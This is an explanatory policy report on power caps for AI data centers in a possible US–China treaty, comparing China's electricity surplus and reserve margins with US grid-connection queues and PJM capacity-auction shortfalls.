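# China's Electricity Surplus, US Grid Limits and Bargaining over Power Caps on AI

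## What a power cap on AI would limit

A power cap on AI is a treaty limit, in megawatts or gigawatts, on the electric power that a country's AI data centers may draw. Each data center is a building or campus that holds thousands of specialized chips, which developers use to train AI models and then to run them for customers. Every operation on a chip uses electricity, so a power cap also roughly limits how much AI a country can develop and use. People who propose limits on computing mainly fear that AI systems will become too capable for humans to control, and they want governments to slow AI development until safety research catches up.

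Such a treaty would have to include the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place. China adds far more generating capacity each year than the United States does, and new American data centers wait years for grid connections. But the United States has more and better chips and already uses much more power for AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement, as reported, limits chips, computing or power.

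### Watts, watt-hours and chips

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total amount it uses. A data center that draws one gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) continuously for a year, or 8,760 hours, uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). A cap would limit power, but national statistics mostly report energy, so comparing the two requires this conversion. For instance, *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) gives a projection that American data centers will use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. Dividing by 8.76 gives about 27 GW of extra continuous draw.

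That projection covers all data centers, including those that store email and stream films, because most statistical systems do not measure AI data centers separately. The nearest proxy is the International Energy Agency's estimate that accelerated servers, which contain AI-type chips, use about 15 percent of data center electricity worldwide. A treaty could not rely on such a proxy and would need to define an AI data center and establish its own count.

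A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce under ideal conditions, and its firm capacity is the part that grid planners count on when demand is highest. A solar farm with a nameplate capacity of 1 GW may produce all of it at noon on a clear day but produces nothing at midnight. If its output averages 20 percent of nameplate, it produces about 1.75 TWh a year, a fifth of what a 1 GW data center uses. If demand peaks after sunset, its firm capacity is close to zero. Planners can usually count most of a coal, gas or nuclear plant's nameplate capacity as firm. Announcements of new capacity nearly always give nameplate figures, which overstate the supply added by countries that build mostly wind and solar.

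Some of the electricity delivered to a data center never reaches a chip. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, while whole-facility power also includes cooling, power conversion losses and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of whole-facility power to IT power. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study that models competition between national AI programs, uses a PUE of 1.14 to estimate the power of eleven large AI sites. At that ratio, a 1 GW facility has about 877 MW for computing, compared with 714 MW at a PUE of 1.4. A treaty that capped whole-facility power would therefore allow more computing at sites with efficient cooling or cold weather. Capping IT power instead would require meters inside the building.

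The last unit, the H100-equivalent, is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that American firms bought in very large numbers from 2022 on and that analysts still use as a standard. Its value depends on the measuring convention. *AI Sovereignty* rates an H100 at 4 petaFLOPS, or 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second, which is the advertised peak for low-precision 8-bit numbers with a shortcut that skips zeros. At 16-bit precision without the shortcut, the figure is about a quarter of that. A chip with no 8-bit mode therefore scores worse on the first convention than on the second, and such choices explain some of the disagreement between published counts.

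*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, equates 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. The chip alone draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling account for the remainder. By that rule of thumb, 1 GW runs about a million H100s.

### Why count megawatts at all

The best argument for a power cap is that big AI sites are hard to hide. A gigawatt data center is visible from space, and *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 post on investor Albert Wenger's blog Continuations, says such sites have "unmistakable power and thermal signatures" and are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones.

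Facilities that house AI chips are visible in principle, but that has not yet produced a full count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a government with spies and inspectors could do much better. The group also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to a building.

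Utilities also meter and bill their large customers for the power they draw, and a grid operator has to know about a load of hundreds of megawatts before it connects. Data centers that generate their own electricity, for example from gas turbines, aren't metered by the utility, though they still need fuel and give off heat. A watt is the same in both countries, whereas a limit on chips would require negotiators to agree on how many Nvidia chips a Huawei chip is worth, which they could argue over for months.

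A power cap also has an advantage over the measure most regulators have chosen, the number of operations used to train a model. That number used to track a model's ability fairly well. According to Epoch AI, the first stage of training, pre-training, once took 90 to 99 percent of the total, so regulators could count nearly all of it by measuring one large run. Developers now also use a lot of computation to generate synthetic data, to distill models (train one model on the output of another) and to train models further in reasoning, and the rules often miss this computation. A power cap would cover all of it, along with experiments and customers' queries, because it all runs on chips that use electricity. Inspectors also wouldn't need to work out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that it is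 likely difficult to tell kinds of work apart by their power consumption when a state is trying to deceive.

A power cap applies equally to a hospital's diagnostic model and an attempt to build superintelligence. Whoever holds the chips decides which of them to use the power for.

The unit's basic weakness is that a megawatt yields different amounts of computing on different chips. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a study of the energy that AI models use, puts the relation in one line:

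$$\frac{\text{throughput}}{\text{power}} = \frac{\text{work}/\text{time}}{\text{energy}/\text{time}} = \frac{\text{work}}{\text{energy}}$$

Throughput is the rate at which a data center does work, such as the number of words it generates per second. When power is fixed, throughput depends entirely on how much work the data center does per unit of energy. If two countries are each capped at 1 GW and one has chips that do twice as many operations per joule, that country gets twice the computing under the same cap. American and Chinese chips differ in how many operations they do per joule.

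A fixed power cap also becomes less restrictive over time. If chips doubled their work per joule every two years, a country under the cap could quadruple its computing in four years by replacing old machines, without drawing more power. Better algorithms would add to that. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap for it to stay as restrictive as it was when they signed it.

### What others have proposed

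Most existing limits are set in numbers of operations (FLOP). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the two best-known legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the American AI Diffusion Framework, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. These thresholds determine who has to comply with further rules, but they don't stop anyone from training a model.

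Draft treaties go further and prohibit AI development above set amounts of computing. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and regulating those above 10<sup>21</sup>. A conference would review these thresholds at least once a year, since dangerous systems will need less computing as methods improve. The fullest recent draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under this agreement, the United States and China would jointly lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitors those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also prohibit post-training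 (the later stages that refine a model) above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, according to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The coalition would track chips from the factory onward and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

The MIRI draft uses power consumption only as one of many clues to where chips are, along with whistleblowers, supply-chain records and inspections. This is because sixteen H100-equivalents draw only about 16 kilowatts, some six hundred times less than the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. A training run at the prohibited level of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is also small for a modern data center. An H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision, so if training achieves 40 percent of that, a million of them, drawing 1 GW, would finish the run in about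 42 minutes. Even 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take them only three days. (No developer could spread a single small run so efficiently over a million chips, but the proportions hold.) A 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit therefore forbids models above a certain size, while a power cap of several gigawatts would leave every model legal and restrict how many a country can train, test and serve at once.

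Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements, including the MIRI draft. They describe limits set in total operations, operations per second or a chip performance score. Five of the eight proposals include monitoring power consumption, each time to detect hidden facilities. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Spreading out training runs is also an argument against any cap that exempts small facilities.

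The industry's own proposals from the autumn of 2026 also use measures other than power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, named five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. None of the five is a limit on power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own loss figures and a list of the approach's drawbacks. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log every workload in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and shift computing away from research on new capabilities. In their example, that research falls from 66 percent of a company's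 computing to 20 percent. The company's total electricity use need not change, whereas a power cap would limit the total but not how the company uses it.

One American bill uses megawatts to help define which buildings its moratorium covers, though it sets no national total. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on March 25, 2026, and a companion bill followed in the House in June. As of August, LegiScan's page on the bill listed no action after its referral to committee. The bill counts a site as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models at scale. A site also counts if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it has either liquid cooling or server racks that can take 20 kilowatts or more.

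Two details of the moratorium are useful to anyone drafting a power cap. The first test covers an owner who splits a large project into separate 19 MW sites, which a megawatt threshold alone would miss. The moratorium also stops upgrades as well as new construction until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and electricity bills, so an owner could not fit better chips into an existing hall, which a simple power cap would allow.

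The proposal closest to a power cap is Wenger's blog post, which calls on the United States to negotiate with China a ceiling on the gigawatts of new data centers. The ceiling would be backed by declared facilities, chip accounting and inspections modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. The post does not specify a number or include treaty text. Its central claim is that the next step in the race, AI that improves itself, depends heavily on adding capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. That seems too confident, since a company that cannot build can still shift chips from serving customers to research. A limit on additions would also let each country keep what it had already built, which favors the country that is ahead.

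A non-exhaustive search of published proposals in early December 2026 found no draft US–China treaty that uses megawatts as its main unit. The search would have missed any draft that officials keep private.

### When a cap costs something

Two designs are the obvious candidates. An equal cap allows both countries the same number of megawatts, and a proportional cap allows each the same percentage of what it ran on some base date. Either one forces a country to run less only if it lies below what that country would otherwise run. Such a cap is binding. Whatever part of an allowance a country could not or would not use anyway is slack, and a country gives up nothing of value today by promising not to exceed a limit that it cannot reach. (It does accept inspections, and it gives up the chance to exceed the limit later.)

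Suppose that without a cap, one country would run 30 GW of AI data centers in a given year and another would run 8 GW. An equal cap of 20 GW would reduce the first country's total by 10 GW and would not affect the second, which would still be 12 GW below the limit. A cap of 5 GW would reduce the first country's total by 25 GW and the second's by 3 GW. A cap of 40 GW would limit neither.

Without a power cap, the amount of AI computing a country runs depends on its chips, electricity and money, and the scarcest of these sets the limit. A country with spare electricity for 100 GW of data centers but chips for only 8 GW will run 8 GW. Until it gets more chips, its surplus electricity doesn't affect how much computing a cap would make it give up. A country with chips for 40 GW but grid connections for 30 GW will run 30 GW and store the extra chips or send them abroad. These shortages change from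 year to year as factories, power plants and transmission lines come into service, so a cap that limits one country in 2027 may limit the other in 2032.

Whether a country would gain or lose from a power cap therefore depends on which shortage stops it first, and at what level. Neither a large supply of electricity nor a congested grid is enough to settle this. An equal cap would force a country short of grid connections or chips to run less only if that shortage would otherwise let it use more power than the cap allows.

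## China's electricity supply and prices in the national statistics

China generated 10,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world's output and 2.4 times the American total, according to *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). That ratio implies about 4,400 TWh for the United States. The difference between the two countries averages roughly 700 GW over the year, while a very large AI site draws about 1 GW.

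The difference in new construction is even larger. China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to official figures in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026), a Bloomberg article. American companies added 53 GW, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

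Chinese agencies publish several electricity series that are easy to confuse. *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (S&P Global, 2026) reports that consumption rose 5 percent in 2025 to 10,368 TWh. The statistics bureau (国家统计局, 2026) reports that generation rose only 2.2 percent to 9,716 TWh, but its figure covers only industrial firms above a certain size. Comparing one year's total with another year's large-firm figure could therefore show a false decline.

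Growth in China's electricity consumption has slowed in 2026. Consumption from January to October was 8,944 TWh, up 3.7 percent from a year earlier, according to *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), a release from China's National Energy Administration (国家能源局). In July the China Electricity Council, an industry association, had forecast growth of 5 to 6 percent for the year. The administration attributes part of the slowdown to an unusually hot October 2025, which made October 2026 look weak by comparison. Consumption by "Internet data services", the category closest to data centers, grew 40.8 percent over the same ten months to 89.2 TWh, an average draw of about 12 GW.

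Generating capacity grew about three times as fast as consumption. It reached 4,160 GW at the end of October, up 10.9 percent from a year earlier, including 1,330 GW of solar and 710 GW of wind, according to *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026), a report on the business news site Yicai (第一财经). In the first ten months of the year, the average plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power, 214 fewer than a year earlier. Ten months contain about 7,300 hours, so the average plant produced about a third of its maximum possible output.

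Much of China's unused generating capacity is idle because of night or calm weather. Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but produced 22 percent of the year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Coal still produced 49.7 percent of the country's electricity in the first half of 2026, when its share fell below half for the first time. The council reported this in CCPIT's *Balancing green power, grid stability* (2026), a China Daily article that a Chinese trade-promotion body reposted.

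### What the new plants add at peak demand

A data center runs day and night, so firm capacity matters more to it than nameplate capacity. According to *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*, a report for state television by 丁, 孙 and 杨 (2026), the council counted 550 GW of additions in 2025, of which 440 GW was wind and solar. The other 110 GW was coal, gas, hydro, nuclear and a few smaller sources. The government's count of total additions was slightly lower.

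How much of the wind and solar can planners count on? A draft government plan aims to raise the average "reliable capacity value" of the two to 8 percent by 2030, according to CCPIT. At 8 percent, planners would count on 80 MW from every 1,000 MW of wind and solar. The council's planning director, Zhang Lin, said that reaching the plan's targets "presents certain challenges", so today's value is presumably lower. The estimate below assumes 4 to 8 percent for wind and solar and 80 to 90 percent for everything else, because coal units break down and reservoirs run low:

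$$440 \times (0.04 \text{ to } 0.08) + 110 \times (0.8 \text{ to } 0.9) \approx 106 \text{ to } 134 \text{ GW}$$

China's 550 GW of new nameplate capacity was therefore equivalent to roughly 105 to 135 GW of firm capacity, or about a fifth to a quarter of the total. Only the 8 percent factor comes from an official document; the others are rough assumptions. New batteries would add some more capacity for a few hours each evening.

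The same conversion reduces the American figures. Developers in the United States planned to add 86 GW in 2026, 51 percent of it solar, 28 percent batteries and 14 percent wind, according to the EIA. That leaves about 6 GW for gas and everything else. In a July report, which the brokerage site Webull reposted in machine translation, the council forecast that China would add 400 GW in 2026, including about 100 GW of conventional plants.

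| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10,600 TWh | about 4,400 TWh |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Additions forecast or planned for 2026 | about 400 GW | 86 GW |
| Part of the 2026 figure that is not wind, solar or batteries | about 100 GW | about 6 GW |

China's lead in plants that can run on demand is therefore even larger than its lead in nameplate capacity. China would still be adding more than three times as much on-demand capacity as the United States if all 24 GW of planned American batteries were included and Chinese batteries were excluded.

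But Chinese demand is also growing, and the council expected the increase in peak demand in 2026 to roughly match the 100 GW of new conventional plants. On that forecast, building 400 GW would only slightly ease the strain on the grid on the hottest evening of the year.

### Building ahead of demand

David Fishman, a Shanghai-based electricity analyst at the consultancy Lantau Group, attributes China's electricity surplus to decades of deliberate overbuilding. In *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), he says that Chinese officials write long-term plans and market rules before anyone invests. The state then funds chosen sectors ahead of demand and accepts that some projects will fail. American power projects depend on private investors, who mostly want their money back within three to five years, but a plant can take a decade to build and pay off.

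The current plan for the power system, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, covers 2026 to 2030. It projects that total capacity will grow from 3,890 GW to 5,400 GW, and batteries and other new storage from 136 GW to 300 GW. It also instructs planners to site computing and power projects together. The research firm BloombergNEF expects much faster growth, with more than 3,400 GW added in five years, according to Energy Connects. The official total is a projection, not a limit, so China may well exceed it, but the pace of growth in 2026 is closer to the government's figure than to BloombergNEF's.

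Chinese power companies invested 1.09 trillion yuan (about $160 billion) in generation and 639.5 billion yuan (about $94 billion) in the grid in 2025, according to *2026年电力行业分析* (2026) by the rating agency Lianhe (联合资信). China Daily's *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (2026) reports that the head of the National Energy Administration has spoken of more than 20 trillion yuan in planned investment across the energy sector by 2030.

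Much of the grid money goes into moving power from west to east. The best sun, wind and river sites are in the west, and most factories and cities are near the coast. China connects them with ultra-high-voltage lines, which typically run at 800,000 volts or more. Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current:

$$P = VI, \qquad P_{\text{lost}} = I^2R$$

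Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter. High voltage therefore makes it practical to send electricity two or three thousand kilometers.

By July 2026 China had 46 such lines in service, and its west-to-east links could carry more than 340 GW, according to an energy official at a briefing reported in *今年迎峰度夏全国用电负荷三创历史新高* (刘, 2026, Science and Technology Daily). The plan's target for 2030 is more than 420 GW. Actual flows are smaller. 丁 and colleagues report that 998 TWh flowed between grid regions in 2025, an average of 114 GW and nearly a tenth of national consumption.

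The alternative is to move the computing. Under East Data, West Computing, a program the government launched in 2021, companies build data centers in power-rich provinces such as Inner Mongolia and Guizhou and serve eastern users over optical fiber. Sending data that far is cheaper than sending electricity. The program set off a construction boom, but transfer speeds proved too slow for AI work that needs real-time responses, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*, and some of the new centers are largely idle.

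Distance accounts for only part of that delay. Light in fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip to a site 2,000 kilometers away takes at least 20 milliseconds, plus whatever the network equipment adds. That can be too slow for controlling a machine or trading shares, but it matters little for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer. Training doesn't depend on users' connections, so the remote provinces are good sites for it, even though they are poor sites for some AI services.

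### How much of it is spare

The most quoted evidence that China has abundant electricity is Fishman's statement to Roytburg that the country's reserve margin has never fallen below 80 to 100 percent nationwide, compared with about 15 percent on American regional grids. A reserve margin is the supply capacity above expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. The figure depends heavily on whether "capacity" means nameplate or firm capacity, which Roytburg's article doesn't specify.

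The official totals allow a check. Demand peaked at 1,508 GW in 2025, and capacity at the end of that year was 3,890 GW, of which 1,840 GW was wind and solar. (Year-end capacity flatters the margin slightly, since the peak came in summer.)

| What counts as capacity | Capacity, end of 2025 | Margin over the 2025 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Every plant at nameplate | 3,890 GW | 158% |
| Every plant except wind and solar, at nameplate | 2,050 GW | 36% |
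| Firm capacity, with the same assumed factors as above | 1,710 to 1,990 GW | 14% to 32% |

China's margin is 80 percent or more only when calculated from nameplate capacity. Fishman said the margin has stayed above a minimum level over the years, which fits a nameplate ratio that has risen as China built solar farms. The American 15 percent refers mostly to firm capacity, so the two percentages measure different things.

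The government's own figure is lower than any in the table. The power-system plan puts the country's "supply adequacy" below 1.1 in 2025 and sets a binding target of above 1.1 for 2030. The plan does not define this ratio, but the natural reading is dependable supply divided by peak demand. On that reading, China's margin in 2025 was under 10 percent, no better than the US margin.

In November 2025, Goldman Sachs forecast that by 2030 China would probably have spare capacity equal to more than three times global data center demand, according to Energy Connects. Commentators usually quote this as about 400 GW. The plan's targets suggest a smaller figure. The plan calls for grid operators to be able to cut peak demand by more than 100 GW, or more than 5 percent of maximum load, which implies a peak of about 2,000 GW in 2030. An adequacy ratio of 1.1 would then mean 200 GW above the peak, and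 400 GW would require a ratio of 1.2.

China could exceed its minimum. The shares in the plan imply that coal and gas capacity will grow by about 400 GW, of which 360 GW would be firm if 90 percent is counted as dependable. The draft renewables plan sets a target of another 300 GW of dependable output at peak times. These additions total 660 GW, while peak demand would grow by about 490 GW, so the margin over peak demand would widen by 170 GW, from at most 150 GW in 2025 to about 320 GW. Operators would have to hold perhaps 200 GW in reserve for breakdowns and heat waves, which leaves 120 GW that new users could count on at any hour. This estimate is crude, and it depends on renewables targets that the council's own planner considers hard to reach. Still, 120 GW is ten times what China's internet data services draw now.

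#### Summer evenings

China's electricity demand reached a record 1,557 GW on August 7, 2026, and 25 provinces and regions set their own records during the year, according to a National Energy Administration notice in 第一财经's *国家能源局：8月7日全国用电负荷入夏以来第四次创历史新高 达到15.57亿千瓦* (2026). In July, an official had warned about extreme heat without wind and evening peaks after sunset. Yet 王 (2026) reported for People's Daily Online, in *国家能源局：全国用电负荷三创历史新高*, that as of July 30, with demand already at 1,553 GW, no province had rationed power or asked customers to cut their use. Officials have an incentive to sound reassuring about supply, but meeting record demand without rationing is evidence that the system had enough.

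Regions differ greatly in how much spare power they have, which the national total does not show. Officials expected some provinces in the east, center and south to run short at peak hours without power from elsewhere, while the northwest had a surplus, according to 陆 (2026), in *夏日经济| 7月以来全国用电负荷两度刷新历史纪录，电力保供两手抓*. On July 14, transfers between provinces and regions reached 278 GW. A new data center near Shanghai would compete with air conditioners for scarce evening power, while one in the northwest would draw on a surplus.

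China has far more spare capacity outside those peak hours. Average demand in 2025 was about 1,180 GW, more than 300 GW below the peak. Coal plants supply about half of China's electricity, averaging roughly 600 GW from some 1,300 GW of capacity, less than half of what they could produce. Fishman told Roytburg that China could fall back on idle coal plants if AI demand outran renewables, which he called "not preferable" but "doable". The figures are consistent with his view for most hours of the year. A data center that could cut its draw or switch to its own generators on a few dozen hot evenings would have access to much more power than the firm margin.

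#### Wind and solar power that goes unused

Curtailment is available wind or solar output that goes unused because the grid cannot take it. China curtailed 6.6 percent of its solar output in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9 percent a year earlier, according to Reuters. In Tibet the rates were as high as 34 percent for solar and 30 percent for wind. If the 6.6 percent rate had applied to all Chinese wind and solar for the whole of 2025, curtailment would have been about 165 TWh, an average of 19 GW, which is more than internet data services now use.

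A data center could not run on this power alone, though. Most of it comes at midday or in windy weather, often far from any large grid connection, and a site that ran only at those times would leave expensive chips idle for most of the day. The government is building more transmission and storage, which would turn some of the wasted power into steady supply.

Officials have also decided to accept substantial curtailment. The plan aims to keep the national utilization rate of wind and solar at around 90 percent, and the rate may fall to 85 percent in the lowest tier of provinces. The plan also excludes curtailment at certain projects that supply nearby users directly, so the published curtailment rate will understate the true one. A rising curtailment rate shows that China builds wind and solar faster than it can absorb them, which doesn't mean it has spare power when and where data centers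 need it.

### What cheap power is worth to a data center

Industrial electricity costs on average 30 percent less in China than in the United States, according to a Bank of America estimate reported by Reuters. Prices vary widely between Chinese provinces and between American states, and large data centers often negotiate their own rates. Provincial subsidies could widen the gap for some sites. A generous estimate of China's advantage would therefore assume that power there costs half as much as in the United States.

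At an American price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a round number for illustration, a year's electricity for one megawatt costs:

$$8{,}760{,}000 \text{ kWh} \times \$0.08 = \$700{,}800$$

At half price the owner saves about $350,000 a year for each megawatt. With the 30 percent discount, the saving is about $210,000.

By the rule of thumb of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that megawatt runs about 1,000 chips. Suppose each costs $30,000, including its share of the server and network, and lasts five years. The chips then cost $30 million, or $6 million a year, and half-price electricity saves an amount equal to about 6 percent of that. If the chips cost half as much, the figure would be 12 percent. Other reasonable prices change these percentages but not the conclusion that chips cost far more than the electricity they use. (On the same numbers, leaving the chips idle for one month while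 they wait for a grid connection costs about $500,000, more than a year of half-price power saves.)

Domestic Chinese chips are less powerful and less energy-efficient than Nvidia's, and Reuters raises the possibility that Chinese firms could make up for this by running more of them. Cheaper power can offset the extra electricity use. If a Chinese chip uses twice as much electricity as an Nvidia chip for the same work, the electricity bill is the same when power is half the price. A 30 percent discount offsets about 1.4 times the electricity use. Firms would still have to obtain the extra chips.

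China's low prices and large grid both help a Chinese company use more power for a given amount of computing. A power cap would end this once it became binding, because the treaty would forbid the company to draw additional megawatts even though it could still afford them.

### What the totals show about AI

National electricity figures indicate that power is not likely, so far, to be what stops Chinese AI from growing. From January to October 2026, internet data services drew on average about 3.5 GW more than in the same months of 2025. In the year to June 2026, China added 110 GW of hydro, gas, coal and similar plants, according to 刘. The increase in demand from internet data services, which includes non-AI uses, equals about 3 percent of that new capacity.

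Forecasts for 2030 vary widely. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects Chinese data centers to use 479 TWh, according to Reuters, and a Beijing Institute of Technology center projects 526 TWh, according to China Daily. The China Electricity Council forecasts 800 TWh for computing, according to the report reposted by Webull. These equal average draws of 55, 60 and 91 GW. Even the highest is about 6 percent of the council's forecast for national consumption. The growth in that forecast for computing, somewhat over 100 TWh or 11 GW a year, would need about a tenth of the firm capacity that China added in 2025.

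The council forecasts that computing's electricity use will grow by more than 100 TWh a year and reach 800 TWh in 2030, which implies something under 300 TWh in 2025. Internet data services, the official category, used only about 63 TWh in the first ten months of that year. The council presumably also counts data centers that telecom companies, banks and manufacturers run for themselves, whose electricity the official statistics put under other headings. The official category already mixes AI with ordinary computing, and these omissions make it too narrow to serve even as an upper limit on China's AI electricity use.

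If China used less power for AI than an equal cap of, say, 30 GW allowed, a national electricity shortage would almost certainly not be the reason. Running 30 GW all year would use about 263 TWh, less than 3 percent of what the country consumed in 2025. The national totals do not measure how many AI chips China has, which chips they are or how many are switched on.

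## American grid queues, capacity auctions and on-site power

Electricity is more likely to limit AI in the United States than in China. Whether a power shortage would keep the United States below an equal cap depends on how long new data centers actually wait for grid power and how much companies can generate for themselves in the meantime.

### How a data center gets connected

A developer first applies to the local utility, giving the site, the peak load and a schedule for reaching it. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator then simulate the network with the new load. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, in normal operation or after a failure elsewhere, and list the upgrades that would prevent it. This study already takes about nine months at some grid operators, according to the law firm White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise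 or justify interconnection rules* (2026), which covers new orders from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the regulator of interstate transmission.

The developer then signs contracts and puts up money. Utilities increasingly ask for large deposits, bank guarantees or a promise to pay for power whether or not the data center uses it, because other customers may have to pay for the new lines if the developer abandons the project.

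A large site then needs its own substation, and high-voltage transformers and circuit breakers take two to three years to arrive, according to the trade newsletter Energy Central. Utilities commonly postpone power delivery because equipment isn't available, often without paying any penalty, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) in *US Grid Constraints*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A utility might, for example, agree to deliver 500 MW in 2027, then move the date to 2029.

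New power lines help only if there are enough power plants to supply them. Where there aren't, somebody has to build one, which takes longer. The developer joins an interconnection queue, pays for studies of the plant's effect on the grid, and signs an interconnection agreement that settles who pays for upgrades. Permits, financing and construction follow. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that manufacturers now take three to four years to deliver gas turbines and their transformers, up from about 18 months. A gas plant therefore takes at least four years to develop, and the most efficient designs can take six.

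Even projects with signed agreements may not get built. PJM runs the grid for all or part of thirteen states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and for Washington, DC. Since 2020, developers there have dropped about 24 GW of projects that had fully signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas. Permit problems accounted for 29 percent of recent schedule changes and supply-chain delays for 23 percent.

### What the queues measure

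Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the standard count of power plants waiting to connect to the grid. Its latest edition, which the American Public Power Association summarized in July 2026, found 2,061 GW of plants and batteries in American queues at the end of 2025, 10 percent less than a year earlier and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that the total had fallen to 1,919 GW by the end of June 2026. Its publisher, Interconnection.fyi, is a data company that helps compile the laboratory's figures and sells its own reports. In August, Interconnection.fyi reported that developers' applications to PJM's first reformed round had since helped add 223 GW in under two weeks, including 103 GW of gas.

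Even 1,919 GW is far more than the capacity of all the country's operating power plants, but most of it will never be built. Of the capacity that entered queues between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. They also withdraw more than 40 percent of projects after signing an interconnection agreement. The queue is therefore a poor guide to future supply, though the waiting times reported for finished plants are actual measurements.

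| Plants that began operating in | Typical wait since joining the queue |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 months |
| 2015 | 36 months |
| 2024 | 55 months |
| 2025 | 66 months |
| First half of 2026 | 58 months |

The first three rows come from the previous edition of the Berkeley laboratory's *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), and the last two from Interconnection.fyi. News stories still often quote the 55-month figure as current, but the newest edition puts the median wait at more than five years for plants finished in 2025, and at well over three years just to reach an agreement. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association that lobbies for faster connections, gives 60 months for 2025, so the exact figure depends on which regions and projects the analysts include.

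These waits are for plants that applied around 2020 or 2021, mostly under older rules, and exclude projects still in the queue. A plant that applies today could wait for a shorter or longer time.

These figures also cover power plants, not data centers, which wait in separate lines that nobody counts nationally. The best-known line is in Texas, where Clean Power Press (2026), a small trade site, puts requests from large users at 226 GW, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024, with about 77 percent from data centers. The grid operator was actively reviewing 86 GW, roughly the most the Texas grid has ever supplied at once. Much of this demand is surely speculative, since developers can ask several utilities to serve the same project and build only where the first one approves it.

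### Two auctions that fell short

PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year, and customers who promise to cut their use can also bid. It sets its target so that, on average, supply would fail to meet demand on only one day in ten years. For the year starting in June 2027, that required a reserve margin of 20 percent, but the December 2025 auction reached 14.4 percent. PJM reported a shortfall of 6,517 MW, the first since the auctions began in 2007.

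The next auction went no better. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), published in July, gives a shortfall of 6,831 MW.

| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Target margin | Margin reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.6% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.4% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.4% |

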